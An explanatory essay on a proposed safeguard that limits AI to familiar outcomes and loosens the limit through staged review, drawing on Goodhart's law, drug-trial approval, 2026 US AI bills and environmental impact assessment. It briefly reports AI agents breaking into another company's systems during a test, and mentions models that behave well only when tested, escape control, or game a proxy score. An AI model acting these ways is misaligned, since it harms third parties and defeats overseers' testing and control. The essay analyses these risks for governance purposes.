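# Staged approval of novel AI outcomes: lessons from drug trials, regulatory sandboxes and environmental review

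## The proposal: keep AI within familiar outcomes, then loosen the limit case by case

Staged approval of novel AI outcomes is a proposed safeguard for highly capable artificial intelligence. An AI system is allowed to produce the kinds of outcomes people already know how to judge, but unfamiliar kinds must pass a series of reviews and trials, starting small, before they reach the wider world. The proposal is modeled on how governments approve new medicines, financial products and large building projects. It responds to a worry about optimizers, which are systems that search many options for the one that scores highest on some measure. A strong optimizer can find options that nobody considered when choosing the measure, including some that score very well but would be terrible.

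### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this worry Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once people use it to steer events. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school can raise its test results by drilling pupils on the test's questions and teaching them nothing else.

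In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example. Suppose people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so an optimizer maximizes x alone. If it starts from x = 3 and y = 3, it moves resources out of beauty until y is zero and x is about 4.25. The true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, when the best possible was about 6.64. But if it starts from x = 2 and y = 2, the same process raises the true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Neth argues that the harm depends partly on how far the neglected thing can fall.

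Researchers have measured the effect in machine learning too. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxy. Beyond a certain point, further optimization lowered the fixed model's score for those answers. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to quantify the loss.

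*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this pattern. In extremal Goodhart, the one most relevant to unfamiliar outcomes, selecting for a high score pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was always too simple. For example, a straight line fitted to slightly curved data can be far off outside the range of those data. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Suppose the goal G equals M + x when the measure M is below some threshold, and M + y when it is above. Observations from below the threshold can determine x, but they contain no information about y, however many there are. The paper's physical example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it.

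Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a more vivid example. A developer wants an AI to cure cancer and shows it records of surgeons cutting out growths, with each operation scored by how many cancerous cells remained. The AI can cut out a growth with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or with a laser, which works much better. It can also dissolve the patient in acid, which removes the cancer even more effectively and so gets the best score. Neither the laser nor the acid appears in the records, so an instruction to copy the surgeons would exclude the laser as well as the acid.

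Armstrong's solution is to look at what else accompanied high scores. Patients whose operations succeeded tended to survive, live for some years and thank the surgeon. Because they lived longer, they also paid more tax and more often developed dementia. If the AI must keep this whole pattern roughly as it was, it can use the laser but not the acid. But it will also make sure that patients still have some pain and their usual risk of dementia, because those were part of the pattern. To prevent this, people would have to tell the AI which parts of the pattern they would gladly lose.

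In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for this danger. Two measures can agree across a small set of options and disagree across a much larger one, so an optimizer that searches the larger set for the maximum of one measure may land on a point that is no better than random by the other. He does not think this proves that every slightly wrong measure leads to disaster. The argument's defenders still need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Without some limit, the argument would also apply to differences between people's values, and nearly everybody would count as dangerous to everybody else. Given these doubts, extremal Goodhart is still a risk that grows with the strength of the search and the distance from known conditions, but it is not a reason to think that unfamiliar outcomes are bad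 as a class.

### When there may be no fact about what people want

Everyone agrees that the score in the acid example was wrong and that a better one would have fixed the problem. *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner's series of five essays on AI systems that learn human values, considers the harder possibility that there is no better score to find.

Steiner's argument starts from the fact that people do not carry a list of their values that an observer could read. To say what somebody wants, the observer has to choose a way of describing them: which of their statements to believe, what to do when their wishes conflict, and how to extend those wishes to circumstances they have never met. Many choices are reasonable, and in ordinary life they lead to much the same answer. They lead to different answers in strange conditions, where even complete knowledge of the person's brain might not settle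 which is right. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay of the series, Steiner argues that the notion of a human preference breaks down in those conditions. He rejects the hope, held by some people, that a clever enough AI could find a wonderful world hidden there.

Moral theories diverge in the same way. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by fixed rules all agree that one should give to charity and not rob the poor, but if they took their theories to extremes, they would aim for entirely different worlds.

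Whether a hidden fact exists makes a practical difference. Steiner imagines ten models of one person's taste in food. Nine rate a new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is about 102, so a system that treats the models as ten guesses at a single truth will serve the meal. That would be sensible if the person had one true taste and any of the ten models might have captured it. If there are only better and worse ways of describing the person, the absurd rating suggests that the models are being used outside the conditions in which they work, and Steiner would give the pessimistic ones more weight.

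The difficulties Steiner lists do not by themselves prove that there is no fact about how people's values apply to strange outcomes, since a fact can exist and still be very hard to infer. If such facts exist, enough study will eventually uncover them. Otherwise, people at some point have to decide how to extend their values, and a reviewer who approves a strange outcome is making part of that decision for them.

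Not every new situation is as bad as this. In AXRP's episode 18 (2022), Armstrong said that a concept sometimes extends to new cases in one clear way, sometimes in several, and sometimes in a mixture of these. He placed small changes of surroundings on the same continuum as upheavals in people's whole understanding of the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term "model splintering" for the way concepts shift as the world changes. Honour is an old example. It was once a single idea but has since split into several, so someone who promised to defend it would now have to say which one they meant.

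### The familiarity constraint and its cost

The familiar region is the range of world conditions in which people's judgements of good and bad are largely settled. A natural response to extremal Goodhart is a familiarity constraint, a rule that an AI may bring about only outcomes inside that region. People form both their measures and their values under ordinary conditions, and a strong optimizer tends to leave those conditions because the extreme scores lie elsewhere. Outside them, either the measure is wrong or there is nothing definite for it to measure. Nobody can repair a measure in advance for conditions they have never met, so it is safer to keep outcomes where the measure works. The rule limits which outcomes are allowed, unlike safeguards that limit how hard the system searches.

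Steiner arrives at nearly the same rule. In his version, people want the world to stay where their preferences make sense, and they want this for its own sake. He also suggests a rough way to find the edge of that region, by comparing many reasonable models of what people want and trusting them less as they begin to disagree, so the edge is blurred.

Roger Dearnaley goes further in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, where he expects a capable AI to keep itself within familiar outcomes. He argues that any system that can do science has to know where its models are valid and grow cautious near their limits. He expects an AI that tries to learn human preferences to treat its models of those preferences the same way, going beyond where they are valid only for desperate gambles and cautious experiments.

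This would make outside review almost unnecessary, but there is a serious objection. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who points out that reality "hits back" at a false belief through failed predictions, while nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. A bridge designed with a wrong theory of wind speed can collapse, but an AI with a wrong theory of what people value may get no such signal, especially if the people affected are unsure themselves. Skill at science is some evidence that a system can recognize the limits of its physical models, but weaker evidence that it will recognize the limits of its picture of human values. That difference is a reason to have someone else make the decision.

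Even a perfectly enforced familiarity constraint would not prevent familiar harms such as war and fraud, so people need other protections against an AI that produces them. A more serious drawback is that the constraint rules out every unfamiliar outcome, including those that people would come to value if they had the chance. An ancient Egyptian would have had no settled opinion on most of modern life, and a familiarity constraint in force at that time would have forbidden much that people now would refuse to give up. Steiner concedes that methods of avoiding large effects can severely hinder anyone with ambitious plans. One reader of his essay raised the further problem that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and because people want AI in order to invent new technologies. The constraint then forbids everything and gives no guidance about what to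 do.

### Staged approval as a compromise

Staged approval keeps the familiarity constraint as the default and adds a procedure for exceptions. An applicant, which may be a firm, a user or the AI system itself, proposes a novel outcome, meaning one outside the familiar region. The proposal must then pass a series of gates, and at each one a reviewer decides whether it can proceed. Early gates allow a small trial at most, and later ones allow wider use as evidence accumulates. If all goes well, people gain experience of the outcome and form settled judgements about it, and the familiar region expands to include it. If it goes badly, the damage stays small. The procedure has to establish both what the outcome does and whether people want it, and regulators have far more practice with the first.

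Three existing regimes offer working models:

- **Drug trials.** Before a company may sell a new medicine, regulators require it to test the medicine on people in phases, usually beginning with small groups and moving to larger ones. Poor results in one phase can stop the medicine from reaching the next.
- **Regulatory sandboxes.** A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, often a financial one, on a limited set of real customers. The regulator often relaxes some of its rules for the length of the trial.
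- **Environmental impact assessment.** The developer of a large project, such as a dam or a motorway, has to provide a written forecast of its effects and of the alternatives before the authorities decide whether to allow it. The forecast comes before any construction, since nobody can build a dam on a few volunteers first.

No one appears to have published a scheme of this kind for AI outcomes, so anyone assessing it must combine separate research on Goodhart's law, on machines that learn human values, and on how drug trials, regulatory sandboxes and environmental review have performed. Armstrong is one of two writers who come close. Continuing his cancer example, he suggests that the AI start with small changes, ask people what they think of those and of larger ones to come, and gradually make larger changes, becoming less cautious as it learns. He adds that an AI good at finding unexpected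 options will also tend to describe them seductively, even without intending to, so it should treat people's approval as noisy and biased evidence. In his version the AI decides how cautious to be, and no independent reviewer checks it.

The other is Dearnaley, whose exception for cautious experiments allows the same thing. He suspects that once very capable AI arrives, the pace of progress may depend less on research or construction than on "doing customer surveys on humans" to learn what they want from the new possibilities. He thinks finding out which trade-offs people will accept in a cure for cancer might be fairly easy compared with finding out how an AI could take over functions of government in a way they would accept. Dearnaley does not say who would run the surveys, or what result would be good enough to go ahead.

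### An example: a treatment that removes the need for sleep

Suppose a health service asks an AI to reduce the harm caused by tiredness, and the AI designs a treatment that removes the need for sleep. A reviewer would see excellent results on the obvious measures: patients are alert at every hour, drowsiness no longer causes accidents, and each patient gains about eight waking hours a day.

The treatment is a less clear case than the laser, which people would welcome as soon as someone explained it, or the acid, which they would reject at once. People have always slept, and they formed their views about rest, work, family life and the night assuming they always would. One reasonable description of a person's wishes puts the extra hours first, which favors the treatment. Another gives weight to the pleasure of sleeping, or to the one part of the day when nobody else has a claim on their time,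 which counts against it.

Some of the questions are medical, such as whether the treatment replaces everything sleep does for the body and brain, and whether harm would appear within months or only after decades. Others concern working hours, including whether the extra time would go to the people who took the treatment or to their employers, and whether a full working week would stay the same length. The hardest questions may concern people who decline the treatment. Could someone who still sleeps eight hours a night keep a job or a university place among colleagues who never sleep, and if not, in what sense would the treatment be voluntary?

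## Deciding what needs approval: a model, an action or an outcome

Before anyone can review the sleep treatment, someone has to decide whether reviewers will examine the AI model that designed it, a particular plan for using it, or the outcome of that plan. In the first case, reviewers would test the model before anyone could use it, and the treatment would then need no review of its own. A plan might be to offer the treatment to 200 night-shift nurses at one hospital. The outcome is the state of the world that the plan would produce, which might at first be a few hundred people who never sleep, and later a country in which most adults never do.

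Reviewing a model is efficient because one decision covers everything people later do with it. But reviewers cannot know what people will ask for, and hardly anyone testing a general-purpose model would think to ask about a world without sleep. A plan is much more specific, but an AI system may take thousands of steps a day, and an unusual plan does not always lead to an unusual outcome. In Armstrong's cancer example, the laser was a new method that left patients in an ordinary condition, alive and healthy. A rule requiring approval for unfamiliar plans would have stopped it, even though people already knew how to value the result. The sleep treatment could be the opposite case. If it were a daily tablet, prescribing and selling it would be routine, and only the result would be new.

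The familiarity constraint limits outcomes, and staged approval is meant to loosen it, so each gate has to be a review of outcomes. Lawmakers and researchers have focused on models instead, but their work shows what any gate needs to function.

### How approval regulation works

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the United States could regulate the most advanced AI models the way its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. They call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

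The definition requires both testing and a veto. President Biden's executive order 14110 required AI developers to report certain test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on them. Many ordinary licenses, by contrast, keep firms out of a market without requiring any experiments.

The two powers also reinforce each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can insist on how the firm tests it. The firm will then run more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the firm would demand of itself. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a company already selling a successful medicine wants to keep the regulator's good opinion for the next one. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments, and little from the final decision.

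Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this workable for medicines. The product is identifiable, because a drug is a particular molecule and the law defines what counts as a new one. The regulator knows which firms are applying. Testing can measure the risks, because doctors have long experience of what drugs do to the liver, for example, and trials include enough patients for ordinary statistics to work. The regulator can see that a firm is running a trial, because the firm has to register the drug first and hospitals and outside scientists take part. Developing and selling a medicine in secret is hard, partly because insurers will not pay for one they do not recognize. Finally, the industry is small enough to supervise, and doctors and other professionals do much of the day-to-day enforcement.

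Not all of these conditions existed at the start. A 1906 American law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block new ones before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell therefore treat a missing condition as one that later laws and institutions might supply.

### Whether AI models meet the conditions

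An AI model is harder to define than a molecule because users can change it after release. They can train it further on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change may make it more dangerous. Somebody then has to decide whether the altered version is a new product. The same uncertainty makes it hard to pool evidence. Surgeons can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who have the same hip implant, but a report about one version of a model may not apply to another.

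Models can also do harm before release. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone can steal a failed model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators would need to approve large training runs as well as releases.

In July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. The bill was written in response to the breach, but it might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and counts only incidents that occur outside structured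 testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The applicants are easier to identify, at least for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of leading developers at roughly five. However, the company that builds a model is often not the one that deploys it. The deploying company may change the safeguards or the setting in ways that matter, and it usually knows less about the model and has fewer resources for testing it. If training becomes cheaper, there will also be more builders.

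Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring risk one of the two greatest obstacles. A drug regulator has a fairly good idea of what might go wrong and can estimate how often it will. With AI, people can sometimes list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, and sometimes they cannot even complete the list. Developers look for dangers by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Another danger, which drugs do not pose, is that training will produce models that behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

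The other great obstacle is enforcement. Regulators may not be able to see what developers are doing. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Developers are reluctant to share information about their models and do not always document their tests. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from his office, adds that the most advanced systems in a laboratory are not always the ones the public sees. Training a leading model does take a great deal of computing power, which the owners of data centers can notice. But a laboratory abroad may escape the rules altogether, and a dangerous model can have effects far from where it was built.

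Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval to work may not exist yet, though they stress that they have not proved that it never could. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. They acknowledge that this advice has a weakness, since medicine regulation improved largely in response to crises, and a severe enough AI disaster might leave no opportunity to improve the rules.

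### The United States in 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. The United States has a voluntary review system, and for a few weeks in June the government used a different law to stop two models.

On June 2, President Trump signed executive order 14409, which set up what Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the order directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

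Ten days later, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, because of concern about their hacking ability. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access resumed on July 1. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes Lieu's complaint that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law because it had nothing more suitable.

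Neither measure is approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The executive order arranged for testing but gave officials no veto. The export controls worked as a veto, but they did not come from a law written for testing models. In practice, the two together may have been closer to a license. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. After June, developers have good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory, but they have no published standard for passing it.

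Four bills would legally require AI models to pass a government check. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, which would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth, the American AI Security Act, would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service.

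| Bill | Who tests the model | How the government could stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By withholding approval, without which a developer may not release an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House |
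| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | By order of the Commerce Secretary | In a House committee since July; one sponsor has outlined a revised version |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | By making recommendations that the developer must generally carry out before release | Introduced on November 10; referred to two House committees |

Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE AI the strongest of the three they compare. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which is earlier than release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Companies would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would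 take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is to oversee both the development and the deployment of advanced AI. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That version would also have stopped states from imposing certain rules. On November 19 one of the bill's two main sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. The other, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and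 colleagues, 2026) described them.

Leading senators from both parties have been negotiating another bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem keen to legislate, but the Republican president, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, will still be in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain for that reason.

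### Delay, incumbents and political abuse

Critics of approval regulation object first to delay. Economists have long argued that patients suffer while they wait for good drugs, and a useful AI model may likewise help no one while officials examine it. In September, when several heads of AI companies called for slower development, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics also fear that developers or their customers will move to countries with looser rules.

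Supporters reply that companies cannot be careful on their own. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that voluntary promises are hard to keep because a company that slows down for safety risks falling behind its competitors. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage, at least within one country. Firms might move abroad, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States and moved toward the American standard, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. That is only one case, and AI models cross borders more easily than medicines do.

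A bill can also limit the delay directly. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without finishing its review. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a gate has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Sixty days might be enough to find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, but it would be far too short to learn what happens to people who give up sleep. Requiring approval for outcomes would therefore mean much longer delays than these bills allow.

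The second objection is that approval protects companies that are already large. Carpenter and Ezell partly support this objection, since they suspect approval works best in industries with only a few firms. Small firms have less money to spend on tests and reports, and a regulator can watch five companies more easily than 500.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes a supporter of FRONTIER as saying that it covers only developers that spend heavily on AI research, so smaller innovators can avoid unnecessary red tape. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. These limits are a good answer to the objection if danger increases with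 size, but a weaker one if a small company can take a large model and make it more dangerous with a cheap modification.

A third worry is political abuse. An official who can stop a model because it is dangerous may also stop one because its maker is out of favor. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. CNA does not claim that the suspension was a punishment, and the government had a plausible security reason for it. But nobody outside the government could easily check the decision, because there was no public standard to compare it with.

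Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would make such a decision much harder. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the models, and developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

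Involving a court and setting a numerical threshold is a serious response to the fear of abuse, though it matters that one of the regulated companies wrote these provisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. These safeguards also have a drawback, because the more precisely a law describes the harm that justifies a veto, the more kinds of harm it leaves out.

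Some critics would prefer to let people sue for damage instead of requiring approval. Carpenter and Ezell answer that a country can have both, as it does with medicines. Lawsuits are also limited for novel outcomes, because a court can award compensation for an injury it recognizes, but someone who regrets living in a sleepless society may have trouble naming the injury or the person who caused it.

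### What a model gate does not ask

The proposed American gates screen mainly for dangerous capabilities. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft both concern imminent catastrophe. SAFE AI adds human oversight and the speed of progress, which are also about keeping control.

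The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is broader. It would require the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists serious damage to civil liberties and to competition among the harms the tests would look for, along with loss of control and attacks on infrastructure. This is closer to reviewing the kind of world a model would help to create, but the bill covers only harms that people already recognize. It has no procedure for a change that some people would welcome and others would hate.

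The model that designed the sleep treatment must know a great deal of biology, so testers might well ask whether it could also help someone make a pathogen. If the developer added good safeguards against that, the model could pass every test in these bills without anyone asking whether people want to stop sleeping. The FDA would presumably review the treatment as a medicine and ask whether it was safe and effective for patients, but not how it would affect working life or people who declined it, because those are not medical questions.

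A perfect test for dangerous capabilities would not fix this either, because the harm would not come from misuse or from a model escaping control. The developer, the health service and the patients could all act legally and with good intentions and still produce a result that people would not endorse.

However, there is a good reason for the narrow scope. Almost everyone agrees that a biological attack would be terrible, so officials can try to prevent one without settling any dispute about how people should live. If they had to decide whether a sleepless society would be good, they would have much more room to impose their own tastes, or those of the party in power. Political abuse is therefore a more serious worry for outcomes than for models. Anthropic's solution would also be hard to apply to outcomes, because nobody can set a threshold in deaths or dollars for a change whose value is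 in dispute.

### Applying the conditions to outcomes

Carpenter and Ezell do not discuss approving outcomes, but their conditions are useful for thinking about it. Some of the conditions are harder to meet for outcomes than for models, and others are easier in some respects.

A drug is an identifiable product because its molecule is the same in every patient, but the outcome of a tablet that lets people stop sleeping depends on how many people take it. If 200 nurses stop sleeping, their hospital may have to adjust its shifts. If half the country stops, employers may come to expect it of everyone, which is a different outcome from the same tablet. An approval therefore has to specify the scale of use as well as the treatment.

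An applicant could also divide an unfamiliar outcome into familiar-looking pieces. An applicant that wanted to abolish sleep might ask to shorten it by half an hour a night, then make the same request 15 more times. The regulator would have to compare each request with the original situation as well as with the last one it approved.

The law can help to some extent, as it did for medicines. A statute might define a novel outcome as one that changes a listed feature of ordinary life, such as the need for sleep or the length of childhood. But the list would be incomplete, because people seldom notice what they take for granted until it changes.

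**Known applicants.** A handful of companies build the leading models, but anyone who uses one could propose a novel outcome, and sometimes the AI system itself would. Drug regulation offers a partial solution. A medicine's sponsor prepares and submits the application and answers to the FDA for the drug, even if another organization discovered it. A regulator of outcomes could likewise require a person or organization to sponsor each proposal and take responsibility for it. An occasional sponsor would still have less reason to behave well than a drug company, which expects to seek approval for other products.

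Some outcomes would have no applicant because no one would have proposed them. For example, many people might begin to let an AI system write their messages to friends. Each would be making a small private choice that gives a regulator nothing to review, but if nearly everyone did the same, friendship might become quite different.

**Measurable risks.** In one respect, this condition is easier to meet for a particular outcome than for a general-purpose model. Testing a model means guessing at everything it might do, but with an outcome, researchers can measure specific things, such as whether people who take the sleep treatment develop heart disease or how many hours they work.

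It is harder to measure whether the result is good. Doctors agree that liver failure is bad for a patient, but people may disagree about whether a longer waking day is an improvement if they spend most of it at work. If Steiner is right, there may be no hidden fact about their preferences for a better test to reveal. Large samples are also hard to get. A trial can enroll thousands of patients, but the effects that matter most here may appear only when a whole society changes, and there are not thousands of countries to enroll.

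A trial of the sleep treatment would involve patients, doctors and employers, so it would be harder to hide than a test inside an AI company. The design work would be less visible. An AI system might simulate many versions of the treatment before the sponsor applied to test one, and the regulator would see only that one.

**Enforceability.** Some outcomes are much easier to bring about in secret than others. Carpenter and Ezell mention that dams and nuclear reactors are hard to build without the regulator's knowledge, and the same would be true of many novel outcomes that need large physical works. The sleep treatment would be much harder to contain if a small laboratory could make it from a recipe, and a new habit that spreads through software might need no laboratory at all. In both cases, regulators would lack the central place to watch that they have when a company trains a large model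 in a data center.

A regulator of outcomes would probably have to enforce its decisions partly through the models. A developer could train a model to recognize when a request would lead to a novel outcome, and to stop until the user showed that a reviewer had approved it. Testers at the model gate could check whether the model reliably respected this familiarity constraint, along with their checks for dangerous capabilities, and reviewers at the outcome gate would decide on exceptions. Enforcement would be only as good as the tests, including their ability to catch a model that behaves well only when tested. It would also fail wherever people could obtain a capable model without the restriction.

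**Supporting institutions.** Doctors, pharmacists and insurers support drug regulation by noticing problems and refusing to deal in unapproved products. Novel outcomes would have some of this support where they resemble something already regulated. For instance, a doctor would have to prescribe the sleep treatment, and a financial regulator would take an interest in a new kind of bank. But each of them sees only part of an outcome. For the sleep treatment, none of them has the job of deciding whether the length of everyone's waking day should change.

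## Forecasting wider effects before anything is tried: environmental impact assessment

Environmental impact assessment comes closer to reviewing whole outcomes than drug regulation does. Officials assessing a dam, for example, must consider the fish, the farms downstream and the towns nearby. The United States introduced the practice in the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, as amended to July 2025). *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) reports that by 2011, 191 countries had rules of this kind or had joined an international process.

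### The steps of an American assessment

The Act applies to projects that a federal agency carries out, funds or permits, but not to private projects with little or no federal money or involvement.

Officials first screen a proposal to decide how much review it needs. They don't have to write anything more about its effects if it falls under a categorical exclusion, which is a category of actions the agency has found to be normally harmless. If they can reasonably foresee a significant effect, they must prepare a full environmental impact statement. If neither applies, or if the significance of the effects is unknown, they write a shorter document called an environmental assessment. They then either declare that the proposal will have no significant impact or prepare a full statement.

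Nearly all proposals take one of the shorter routes. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny estimate in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* that agencies make 50,000 decisions a year under the Act and write full statements for 1% of them. The true share may be lower. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, counted 1,903 final statements between 2010 and 2024, or about 127 a year, in its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), although it left out supplements and a few other kinds. The exact share is unknown because government-wide data on most of these reviews are not readily available, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

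When a project needs a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study. This step is called scoping. The agency also writes a short description of the project's purpose. Officials only have to consider alternatives that serve this purpose and are technically and economically feasible, so a narrowly defined purpose can exclude a good alternative before anyone examines it.

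The agency next publishes a draft that describes the setting, the alternatives and the likely effects of each. The alternatives must include taking no action. When Ulibarri and colleagues described the process in 2019, the public typically had 45 days to comment on the draft. The agency then answered the comments in a final statement, waited about 30 days, and published a record of its decision, with its reasons and any measures it would take to reduce the harm.

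### A ski resort and a herd of deer

In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation asked the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no action to a resort with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It forecast the effects of each on water, soil, air, wildlife and transport, among other things.

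In its forecast for no action, the Forest Service assumed that landowners in the valley would go on building houses and burning wood, and it expected air quality to fall below state standards unless someone intervened. If it had compared the resort with the valley as it stood that year, it would have blamed the resort for pollution it expected anyway.

The effect on deer was more contentious. Washington's Department of Game warned that the state's largest migratory herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a decline of about 15%. The final statement included both figures. The Forest Service decided to permit a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option, and told its local supervisor to find ways to protect the deer and the air.

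Four organizations objected, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989, available on FindLaw). A lower court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a developed plan for reducing the harm, and that it had to describe the worst case if it could not properly estimate the effect on the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. Justice Stevens wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, as long as it had studied and disclosed that loss.

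Environmental assessment is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because no finding in an impact statement obliges an agency to refuse a project. Other laws, such as those that limit pollution, may require refusal. Stevens thought the procedure would still influence decisions, because officials who must publish an unwelcome forecast come under pressure to respond to it, and because other public bodies learn of the forecast in time to act.

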